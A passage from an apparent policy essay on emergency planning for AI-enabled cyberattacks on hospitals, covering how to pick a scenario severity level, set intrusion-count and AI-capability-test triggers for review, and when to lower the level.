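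Regret is probably the best of these rules for choosing a severity level, provided that someone can describe how each scenario could happen and that some plans would do better than others in it. The budget then determines how much of the chosen plan the organisation can build. Writers can reasonably stop adding scenarios once several new ones in a row fail to change the plan.

### When to change the level

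A level chosen this way can go out of date quickly. The American planning scenarios kept shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on observations that would make them review their scenarios, but their method doesn't specify which ones.

The incident-response team can use its reverse stress test to choose a trigger for reviewing the severity level. The team normally handles about 20 intrusions a week, or 80 every four weeks, and its plan becomes fragile once the average reaches 25 to 30 a week. It could therefore review the level whenever it handles more than 100 intrusions in four weeks. If intrusions are independent, this would produce a false alarm about once every six years. The team would detect a rise to 30 a week within four weeks about 96% of the time, but a rise to 25 only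 about half the time. A lower trigger would detect smaller rises but produce more false alarms.

Counting intrusions gives a warning only after attacks have increased. Tests of AI models can give the official an earlier one. The best open-weight model was recently about seven months behind the best closed one. If a closed model breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network without expert help, the official might therefore have only months before gangs can run a similar model without safeguards. New equipment and legal powers may take longer than that to arrange, so the review should start as soon as a closed model succeeds in such a test.

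A near miss should also lead to a review if it includes a step that the scenario had only assumed, as the break-ins disclosed in July 2026 did. The plan itself can also change. If the incident-response team loses a quarter of its staff and can handle only 30 intrusions a week, a smaller shock will break the plan even though the attackers have done nothing new.

Each trigger needs a deadline and a named person who must act on it. Otherwise officials may spend the first month discussing whether the observation counts. They also need scheduled reviews, perhaps every six months, to catch changes that no trigger covers.

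Officials should be able to lower a severity level as well as raise it, or each frightening story will leave the plan permanently more expensive. They could justify lowering it if, for example, hospitals no longer shared the software supplier through which the severe scenario's attack spread. They shouldn't lower it because of a failed exercise, since that would only hide the weakness the exercise found.
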